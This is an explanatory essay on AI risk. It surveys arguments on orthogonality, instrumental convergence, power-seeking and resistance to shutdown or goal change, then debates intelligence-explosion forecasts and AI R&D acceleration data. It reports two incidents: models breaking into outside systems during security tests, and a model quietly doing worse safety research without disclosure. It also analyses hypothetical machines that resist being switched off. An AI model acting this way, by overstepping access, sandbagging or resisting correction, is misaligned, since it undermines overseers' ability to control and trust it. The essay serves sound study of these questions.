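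AI put this view to the test in 2026 by settling several famous conjectures within months. In July, Terence Tao wrote a post that he called a "digestion" of the counterexample AI had found to the Jacobian conjecture. The question was already settled, but Tao evidently thought a mathematician still had something to do, as Thurston would have expected.

If understanding is the aim, machines can't take it away by being better at it, just as a friend can't learn French for you. Machines might explain a proof better than Tao does, but readers would still have to follow the explanation themselves. Mathematicians may end up understanding far more than they would have discovered alone.

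But Tao has one of the most secure reputations in mathematics, so his post is poor evidence of how others feel. If a doctoral student spends three years on a problem and a model then solves it overnight, the student loses the credit and perhaps a career. Mathematicians award jobs and prizes largely for being first to prove something difficult. They could decide to reward explanation instead, but universities and governments also pay for mathematics because they want results. Chess professionals can earn a living because the public likes to watch people play, but few people have ever wanted to watch mathematicians prove theorems.

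## Whether greater intelligence brings dangerous aims

If machines surpassed people, how much people lost would depend largely on what the machines tried to do. Some optimists expect superior machines to be kinder than we are because they would be wiser. Socrates argued that nobody does wrong knowingly, and a lot of cruelty does depend on mistakes. The people who burned witches believed that witches spread disease and ruined harvests, and would have had no reason to burn them if they had known better.

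But knowledge is useful to cruel people too. A torturer has to know what hurts, and a swindler who understands his victims can take more of their money. So although kindness may require some intelligence, people, at least, can be intelligent without being kind.

Steven Pinker gave a better reason for optimism in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), one that doesn't require machines to become kind. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that this is separate from having any particular goal. Humans often want to dominate one another because they evolved by competing. Engineers don't need to build that wish into a machine, and it won't appear just because the machine is clever.

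Pinker is probably right that goals are separate from intelligence, so a clever machine needn't want to dominate people. But his argument also counts against anyone who expects wisdom to bring kindness, because the machine needn't want to be good to people either. Most of the philosophers who fear superior machines agree with him about goals and intelligence, but they think a machine could be dangerous without any wish to dominate.

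### Danger without malice

Nick Bostrom set out the two claims behind this fear in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). One, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any final goal could in principle go with almost any level of intelligence. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom's examples included counting grains of sand. The thesis's name comes from the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a point's position along one doesn't determine its position along the other.

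Bostrom thought human motives were a poor guide to a machine's. In a passage quoted in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that members of an intelligent social species might be loyal to their group, resent free-riders and care about their reputations, but that an artificial mind need not care about any of this for its own sake.

Bostrom's other claim, instrumental convergence, was that many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same intermediate goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations. He listed survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

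Suppose, then, that a superintelligent machine wants only to count the sand on Earth. It has nothing against people. But it can't count if they switch it off, and it will count less if they give it another goal. It could also count faster with more robots and more energy, which people are using for other things. So it has reasons to resist people and to take what they have, although it neither hates them nor enjoys power. (None of this depends on the machine having real desires, which John Searle denied it could have.)

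This answers Pinker's argument, but it establishes less than it may seem to. A reason to take power can be outweighed by other reasons, and the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend this modest claim but then rely on a much stronger one about which goals machines are likely to have. The criticism is fair, because something possible can still be unlikely. Georges Perec wrote a novel without the letter *e*, but we shouldn't expect the next novel we open to lack it. Still, the modest claim shows that we can't count on intelligence alone to make a machine safe.

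### Could a wise machine keep a foolish goal?

Some philosophers don't accept even the modest claim, at least for machines that are intelligent in the way people are. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce the usual case for danger to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that this case uses "intelligence" in two senses.

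They think the first premise is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. They think the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. An argument is invalid if it relies on a word that changes meaning between premises. For example, feathers are light, and what is light can't be dark, but it doesn't follow that feathers can't be dark, because "light" refers first to weight and then to color.

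Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who fear such a machine suppose it could realize that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but they don't suppose it could realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. If the machine can think far enough beyond the game to consider bribing its opponent with money from a bank robbery, it should also be able to ask whether winning is worth it.

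The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a machine could consider whether to change its goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argues that it would need some standard for comparing goals, and that the only one it has is its present goal. A machine whose goal is to make paper clips would judge a new goal by whether adopting it would lead to more paper clips, which it usually wouldn't.

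In unusual cases, a machine would agree to change its goal. Häggström imagines a machine that values paper clips, and a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paper clip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The AI also promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paper clips if the machine does so. The machine would agree for the sake of the paper clips. Häggström concludes that both premises require only instrumental intelligence.

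He seems to be right that understanding a reason is different from being moved by it. A man can follow a vegetarian's arguments and still eat meat. But Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind. People mostly don't have one. We have many aims that we have never ranked exactly, and thinking about them sometimes changes them. A machine with a similar mix of aims might reason its way out of either foolish or good ones.

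Häggström also says that intelligence would guarantee good behavior only if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. Kant thought that greater rationality brings both moral insight and the motivation to follow it, while David Hume denied this. Philosophers still argue about all three conditions.

Even if all three conditions hold, objective morality might not favor keeping us alive. Bostrom considered the possibility that pleasure is the only good. If so, a machine that knew it might replace us with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible, since human brains are very inefficient at producing pleasure. Häggström doubts that the three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out, so he treats the possibility as a reason to lower the estimated risk but not to dismiss it.

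Müller and Cannon also accept that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. They deny only that this would be the work of a superintelligence in the general sense, a distinction that would matter little to the people harmed. They add that they could be wrong, and that the stakes are high enough to make the risk worth investigating.

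### One outcome or three

A small example makes instrumental convergence easier to judge. An agent stands at a fork. The left path leads only to outcome A. The right path leads to a second fork, where the agent can choose B, C or D. Someone sets the agent's preferences by drawing a random score for each outcome, using the same method for all four and allowing no ties. The agent knows the scores, cares only about the outcome, and always chooses the highest-scoring outcome it can reach.

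Each outcome has one chance in four of getting the highest score. If A gets it, the agent goes left, and otherwise it goes right. So it takes the path with more outcomes three times in four, although nobody gave it a preference for having choices. If the right path led to 99 outcomes, it would go right 99 times in 100.

Being switched off is a little like the left path, since not much can follow from it, and staying on is like the right one. This suggests that an agent whose goals we don't know would tend to keep its options open, and therefore to avoid being switched off. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general theorem of this kind in 2021. In one example, an agent can shut down for good or enter one of two rooms in which it can still move around. Of all the ways to assign a given set of rewards to the possible states, at least as many favor entering a room as favor shutting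 down.

The agent has to make the second choice itself, however. If it scores A at 6, B at 2, C at 9 and D at 4, it goes right to get C. But if chance picks among B, C and D, the right path is worth only 5 on average, and the agent goes left. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that when chance picks, the agent is equally likely to go left or right, provided that the scores are independent and are as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it.

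Paths that keep more options open may also carry a penalty. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and going right lowers the score by 0.25, the agent goes right only about half the time. If going right lowers it by 0.5, the agent does so about 27 percent of the time. A machine that had to fight people to stay switched on would face a penalty of this kind, and we can't say how large it would be without knowing the machine's goals.

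The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) raises a stranger objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He imagines replacing the single switched-off state with a large network of states called Dreamland. A machine that enters can move around inside but never leave, and it can only do something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains 100 outcomes and the other path still leads to three, an agent with random scores will choose Dreamland about 97 percent of the time.

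We can learn little about which path a machine will take by counting the outcomes on each path, though the original argument depended on that count. If the count were a good guide, perhaps we could make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. Hardly anyone will believe that, because an intelligent machine would surely notice that 100 ways of counting sheep are much the same thing.

The most important limitation is that nobody assigns a real system's preferences at random. Thorstad considers a man who could help an old lady across the street or rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffled the values he places on these four acts, he would prefer one of the crimes in three arrangements out of four. It doesn't follow that he had a 75 percent chance of becoming a criminal, because his genes and upbringing didn't shuffle his values. Training a machine is far from perfect, but it doesn't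 assign preferences at random either. The example therefore shows which outcome we should think more likely if we know nothing about an agent's goals, but it can't show that a trained system would seize power.

### How far a machine would go for power

Even a machine that tends to keep its options open may not seek very much power. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together: that power would be useful to agents with many different goals, that such agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power to shape its future. The argument for danger depends on the third claim, which can be false even if the first two are true. For example, money is useful to nearly everyone and most people work for it, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things.

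Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even the claim about usefulness needs more explanation, because nobody can say what is useful for a goal without an account of what it means to promote one. For example, a bigger warehouse may promote the goal of making paper clips compared with doing nothing, but not compared with spending the same money on wire. Sharadin doubts that the existing accounts of promotion can support the frightening conclusions.

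Gallow grants the defenders of instrumental convergence some generous assumptions and examines how much of their claim remains. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. With more acts, or several choices in a row, he finds that Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, allow more choices later, and, at least in many simple cases, preserve its present desires.

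None of these biases is a drive to survive or to collect resources. Suppose Sia can stop a game and live, or play a round of Russian roulette and then, if it survives, face the same choice again. If Sia picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, it will probably play, because far more of the possible plans begin with roulette than with stopping. The bias toward having more choices later can therefore lead an agent to risk its life.

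A bias can also make an act more likely while leaving it unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

The bias toward preserving desires comes closest to Bostrom's list. If Sia lets someone change its desires, its future choices will serve the new desires instead of the ones it has now. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals in this way, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. Even if they are right, a machine that plans ahead while it still has the old goal could see that a change would ruin the plan, and try to prevent it.

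Gallow concedes that instrumental convergence contains some truth and that this may give us reasons to worry, but he denies that it supports Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. He doesn't show that real machines would be safe, either. He thinks we can find out how dangerous they are only by studying the desires they are likely to have.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to Bostrom. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines an agent's power as the range of outcomes, or chances of outcomes, that it can bring about. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, as more money or energy roughly does, the agent is virtually certain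 to choose it.

Survival fits this definition well. A machine loses no options by surviving, since it can still do nothing, which is all a destroyed machine can do. Free information also fits, since an agent can always ignore what it learns.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so there may be no answer to which position gives more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a 25 percent chance and leaves the other nine equally likely. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the others equally will want the first position, while an agent that loves one outcome and cares nothing for the rest will want the second, which gives that outcome a 25 percent chance instead of about 11 percent. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that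 no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

The difficulty largely disappears for an agent that could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent would want such power whether it hated one particular outcome or loved one. Tarsney thinks most goals would tempt an agent to seek it, unless the agent already expected to do very well without it or the attempt had serious drawbacks. But he thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for anything like absolute power.

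Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than this may suggest. Neither thinks that an agent with random goals will always take whatever power it can, or claims that real machines will have random goals. Tarsney doesn't defend the orthogonality thesis, and he accepts that machines might turn out to have values that make them avoid power or use it well. He also notes that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would give way to any of the others, each has absolute power over the toppings. Machines and people can't all have such power if they want different things and won't give way.

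If Tarsney is right, the argument for danger is weakest when a machine is one of many and would have to give up a lot to gain power, and strongest when it could take over while giving up little. Good behavior from weak machines would then be poor evidence of how strong ones would behave. Tarsney points out that a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason for alarm.

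### Whether training gives machines better aims

All of this would matter much less if engineers could reliably give machines decent aims. Thorstad thinks recent models give some grounds for hope. In an example from Stuart Russell, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumors so that it can test its drugs. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, it refused on the grounds that the point of curing cancer was to save lives and reduce suffering.

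This is good evidence that a language model won't misinterpret instructions as badly as the machine in Russell's story, since training on human writing makes it fairly good at interpreting what people mean. But Thorstad was asking about an imaginary case, and a model that gives the right answer may not act on it when it has a task to finish.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, then at Victoria University of Wellington, expected engineers to correct machines' aims as they went along. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) accepts that if a superintelligence ever formed the goal of killing us, we could probably do little to stop it. He thinks progress in AI is unlikely to produce a machine with that goal, because the ability to make and carry out plans comes by degrees. IBM's Watson, for example, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch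 as New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there.

Agar calls such machines clumsy agents. If a clumsy agent has a bad goal, people will probably notice, as they would if a robot vacuum cleaner began ramming anything the size of a person. They can then rewrite its program. By the time machines become skillful agents, they will have had a long moral education, and there will be many of them to keep each other in check.

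Agar compares making AI safe to making batteries that give electric cars a longer range. Nobody in 2016 had the better battery, but people knew roughly where it would come from. He concedes that the risk of an unfriendly superintelligence isn't zero and that his argument is no guarantee. He also worries about malicious people gaining control of knowledgeable but clumsy machines. His argument depends on the machines' mistakes being small enough for people to survive and obvious enough for them to notice.

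In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. The company concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly. This is a mild version of the danger Bostrom described, in which a machine does wrong without malice because it gives too much weight to its task and too little to everything else. But recklessness in a task that people have set differs from seeking power, and people found out what had happened, as Agar would have expected.

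In November, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. This is harder to fit into Agar's view, because people are much less likely to notice a machine that quietly does a job badly than one that rams them. But doing a job badly doesn't give a model resources or control over people, so this isn't evidence of power-seeking either.

Both companies want their models to behave well, so both reports suggest that training can leave a capable model with aims its makers didn't intend. They don't show that aims get worse as intelligence increases. They also don't show what the same models would do if they had a real chance to take power easily, which is the case that matters most if Tarsney is right.

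## Whether machines could pull ahead too fast for people to respond

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans were destroying the ozone layer. Governments took 13 years to agree on the Montreal Protocol, which phased the gases out, but they still acted in time because the damage built up slowly. If machines surpass people at a similar pace, people may also have time to correct the machines' bad aims.

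Suppose a government takes two years to notice a dangerous kind of machine and ban it. If the machines' abilities double every two years, the machines will be twice as capable when the ban takes effect. If their abilities double every two months, the machines will be about 4,000 times as capable, and the government may no longer be able to enforce anything against them.

Some people who know the AI companies well think the faster case is close. The podcaster Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, a safety researcher, sees a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year unless companies slow down. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, also doubts that anyone would react in time. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes him as saying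 that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

### The last invention

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, gave the classic argument for a sudden jump in machine intelligence. In his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with the potential of the baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected progress to become "explosive" at this point, far faster than any science had ever seen, and guessed that this would happen in 1978.

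He noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. One of the book's editors added a more serious doubt, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them.

Good's better-known paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), gives the argument in a tighter form:

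1. An ultraintelligent machine could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

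The last step doesn't follow from the others. Suppose the first machine builds one that is 10 percent better, which builds one 5 percent better, which builds one 2.5 percent better, and so on. Every machine improves on its maker, but none is more than about 21 percent better than the first.

In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), David Chalmers added the premise that Good needed. His argument runs roughly like this:

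1. People will build a machine that is more intelligent than any person.
2. A gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines.
3. Each machine will use that ability to build a better one, unless something prevents it.
4. So each generation will surpass the one before by at least the same proportion.
5. After enough generations, there will be a machine as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

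If each generation of machines were 10 percent more intelligent than the last, fifty generations would multiply intelligence by about 117. Chalmers allowed that a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban might interrupt the process. He also didn't think it had to be quick. At one generation a year, it would take half a century, and people would have plenty of time to object. A sudden jump would also require the generations to become shorter.

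### What the returns have to be

A simple model shows how much depends on the proportional gain. The first machine has an intelligence of 1, and each machine's yearly rate of improvement equals its intelligence raised to a power *r*. A machine with an intelligence of 4 improves at a rate of 2 if *r* is 0.5, 4 if *r* is 1, and 8 if *r* is 1.5. The table shows how long intelligence takes to double.

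| Intelligence rises | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 to 2 | 9.9 months | 8.3 months | 7.0 months |
| from 2 to 4 | 14.1 months | 8.3 months | 5.0 months |
| from 4 to 8 | 19.9 months | 8.3 months | 3.5 months |
| from 8 to 16 | 28.1 months | 8.3 months | 2.5 months |
| from 512 to 1,024 | 18.7 years | 8.3 months | 9 days |

When *r* is below 1, the machine gains more each year than the year before, but each doubling takes longer than the last because the machine's added intelligence doesn't fully offset the growing difficulty. When *r* is exactly 1, it does, and intelligence grows like money at compound interest. Chalmers's premise, read as a claim about progress per year, guarantees only this compound growth.

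When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With an *r* of 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that any number of them would fit into the first 24 months. No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so *r* must eventually fall. In an intelligence explosion, *r* stays above 1 long enough for machines to become far more intelligent than people.

If *r* is no higher than 1, there will be no explosion, but steady growth could still be dangerously fast. If intelligence doubled every 8.3 months, it would rise a thousandfold in just under seven years, less time than many countries need to build a railway line.

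### Thorstad's case against the explosion

David Thorstad argues in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024) that the returns will probably be too small for an intelligence explosion. His main reason is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers pick the easy ones first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

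This isn't decisive, because chip density doubled about twenty times over the period, so each doubling was only about 15 percent harder than the one before. If every doubling had also doubled the number of chip researchers, the next one would have taken a little over half as long. In the model, that is an *r* of about 1.8. Denser chips don't produce more chip designers, but a better AI researcher may do the work of several older ones, and its owner can copy it.

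Thorstad could answer that this assumes too much about what better machines contribute. He points out that computing power has grown exponentially while performance at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting has improved only in a roughly straight line. But a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another. In chess ratings, every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Nobody has a scale for intelligence that settles which description is right.

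His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI did 90 percent of a research project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only ten times as fast, however clever the AI was. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined a real case in which Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code. AI may have made coding at least 23 times as fast, but the researchers shifted their time to other work because extra code was of limited use without it. Or AI may have sped up coding much less, and the code was more valuable. Either way, one cannot assume that research went eight times as fast.

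The usual reply is that machines will eventually do the remaining 10 percent too. But they would still have to run experiments, which need computers, and new data centers take years to build. So the present dispute is mostly about a software-only explosion, in which AI keeps finding ways to get more out of the computers it already has.

Progress in AI software may depend more on growing computing power than it seems to. Some improvements in training methods help small models a little and large ones a lot. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. If much past progress was like this, it would have been slower without ever larger computers. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, based on his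 guess about how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data needed to check this.

Thorstad's last main point is that physics limits how far machines can improve. Engineers can't make transistors smaller than atoms, and computers need energy and cooling. These limits guarantee that an intelligence explosion would end, but not that it would end at a level people could cope with. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so energy alone can hardly prevent a machine from being much more intelligent than we are.

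Chalmers defended his premise partly by comparing Turing with an average person. A modest difference in ability seems to have made an enormous difference in what Turing could design. Thorstad rightly replies that this shows good returns at one point at most, while the argument needs them at every stage. But it is equally hard to infer poor returns from chips, since no chip has ever designed another by itself, and better evidence wasn't available until AI was doing a good deal of AI research.

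### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure this. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. They concluded, as quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

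The main public measurement combines scores on many tests into one index. Anthropic's models gained points on it 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is less certain than this interval suggests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

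METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. AI mostly helped human researchers, and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drove the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take the 80 percent on trust. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out.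 Should they be?* (2026) notes that critics already doubted whether METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

Even if every figure is right, a doubled pace doesn't show that *r* is above 1. If each point on the index stands for the same amount of added ability, the model with an *r* of 0.5 would also double its pace once intelligence had quadrupled. If each point stands for the same *percentage* gain, intelligence now doubles in half the time, which would fit an *r* above 1. But one big improvement in training methods would produce the same pattern. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to see several speed-ups in a row, each coming sooner than the last, without much help from extra staff or computers.

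A good candidate for the one big improvement is training models to reason at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the pace of progress in OpenAI's models doubled in 2024, when the company began this training. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025 and looks much the same, so perhaps the company was only getting the same benefit later. Epoch AI, a research institute, also found that the earlier acceleration coincided with reasoning models, and that one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

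METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. But it had seen internal evidence on the later months that nostalgebraist hadn't. They therefore disagree mainly about 2026, for which the relevant evidence is secret.

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident. Another finding suggests that bottlenecks exist. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right and the company's progress had only doubled, something other than their own work was limiting it. They may also have overestimated how much the model helped, as people often do with a tool they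 like.

### How much research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

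The rise is extraordinary, but the figure measures who leads the work, not how much faster the work goes. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be too generous or inaccurate. Todd's extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter was, which is doubtful because companies usually automate the easiest work first.

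AI models did less well in an earlier METR experiment. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Human experts needed roughly $2,500 worth of work for each further 1 percent improvement. The models could spend up to $10,000 per attempt, and the best of them, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5 percent. Companies have since replaced those models, so the result is a poor guide to what AI can do now. It is better evidence of how hard improvements become once the easy ones have been made.

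In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter research tasks than test-based forecasts predicted, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who estimated a model of self-improving AI and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with chips, this lowers *r* but does not necessarily bring it below 1.

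### OpenAI's loss curve

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported a different kind of measurement. Companies first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Pachocki gave a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the actual next piece rose from about 37 to 47 percent.

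METR analysts Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that pretraining loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The sevenfold figure, though larger, is weaker evidence of an explosion than the twofold one, because the earlier pace was unusually slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi writes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because OpenAI was improving its models mainly through later stages of training. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement, though Zvi doubts that it is.

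gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for the bend. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this first stage of training, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of human research and spare computing power all at once. OpenAI's account is similar. In a footnote, Pachocki credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computers and only in smaller part to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

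Loss also leaves out a lot. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own curve in reply and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Two broader measures of capability show no bend matching the one in OpenAI's curve, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR has suggested that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use a longer output.

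### Twenty percent or more than fifty

On November 27, 2026, Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI. They disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at 10 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent.

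Erdil said the main difference was how much they believed in a software-only explosion. Such an explosion would require AI to keep making better use of a fixed stock of computers, through many rounds of improvement, until perhaps ten years of progress took six months. He didn't think the evidence justified much confidence that this would happen. His median date for full automation is 2040.

Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot. He also expects AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly. He thinks people will probably lose control to machines with the wrong aims unless companies slow down substantially.

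This view depends on two uncertain steps, full automation and then a huge acceleration. Someone who gave the first a 75 percent chance of happening before 2029, and the second a 70 percent chance of following, would put the chance of both at about 52 percent. The evidence from Anthropic bears mostly on the first step. It shows that AI is doing a growing share of the work and probably speeding it up, but nobody has yet observed what happens when people are no longer needed.

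Pachocki and Patel both think mathematics may show what to expect. AI went from minor mathematical results to famous ones within months, and Pachocki thinks a similar rush of discoveries about how to train AI could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Researchers often overlook simple ideas for years, so a tireless machine might find many of them. But a new training method has to be tested by experiment, whereas a computer can simply check a proof, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Pachocki concedes that his field relies more on experiment than mathematics does. If experiments limit the pace of research, even a machine far better at research than any person could have to wait for results.

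The two men agreed on more than Patel had expected. Both thought that even the lower estimate was high enough for governments to need a workable plan, and that it was unwise to antagonize China if such a plan might require a treaty with it.

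## What the fear's origins, expert opinion and past false alarms can show

When people who follow AI as closely as Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree, readers who can't check the technical arguments have to rely on indirect evidence, as most of us do when we choose a surgeon. They usually ask where the fear comes from, what experts think, and whether similar warnings came true in the past.

### Where the fear comes from

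In his essay "Intelligence: A History" (2017), the philosopher Stephen Cave explained the fear through the history of the idea that the most intelligent should rule. Western thinkers have held this idea since Plato, and men used it to justify ruling over women, slaves and colonized peoples. Cave argued that anyone who has absorbed this tradition will naturally expect a cleverer machine to rule over them. He thought this helped explain why so many of those warning about AI were white men, who were used to being at the top.

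The religion scholar Robert Geraci traced the story instead to ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he compared them with the predictions of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In both, a flawed world is about to give way to a perfect one, where people will live on in new and better bodies. Geraci was mostly describing a hope, but some people die in a traditional apocalypse, so writers can also draw on it for stories in which machines kill us.

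Psychologists have asked whether the fear comes from people's wish to be unique. IEEE Spectrum's *Study* explains one version of this idea, the threat-to-distinctiveness hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, robots that seem too similar to people are disturbing because they blur the line between people and robots.

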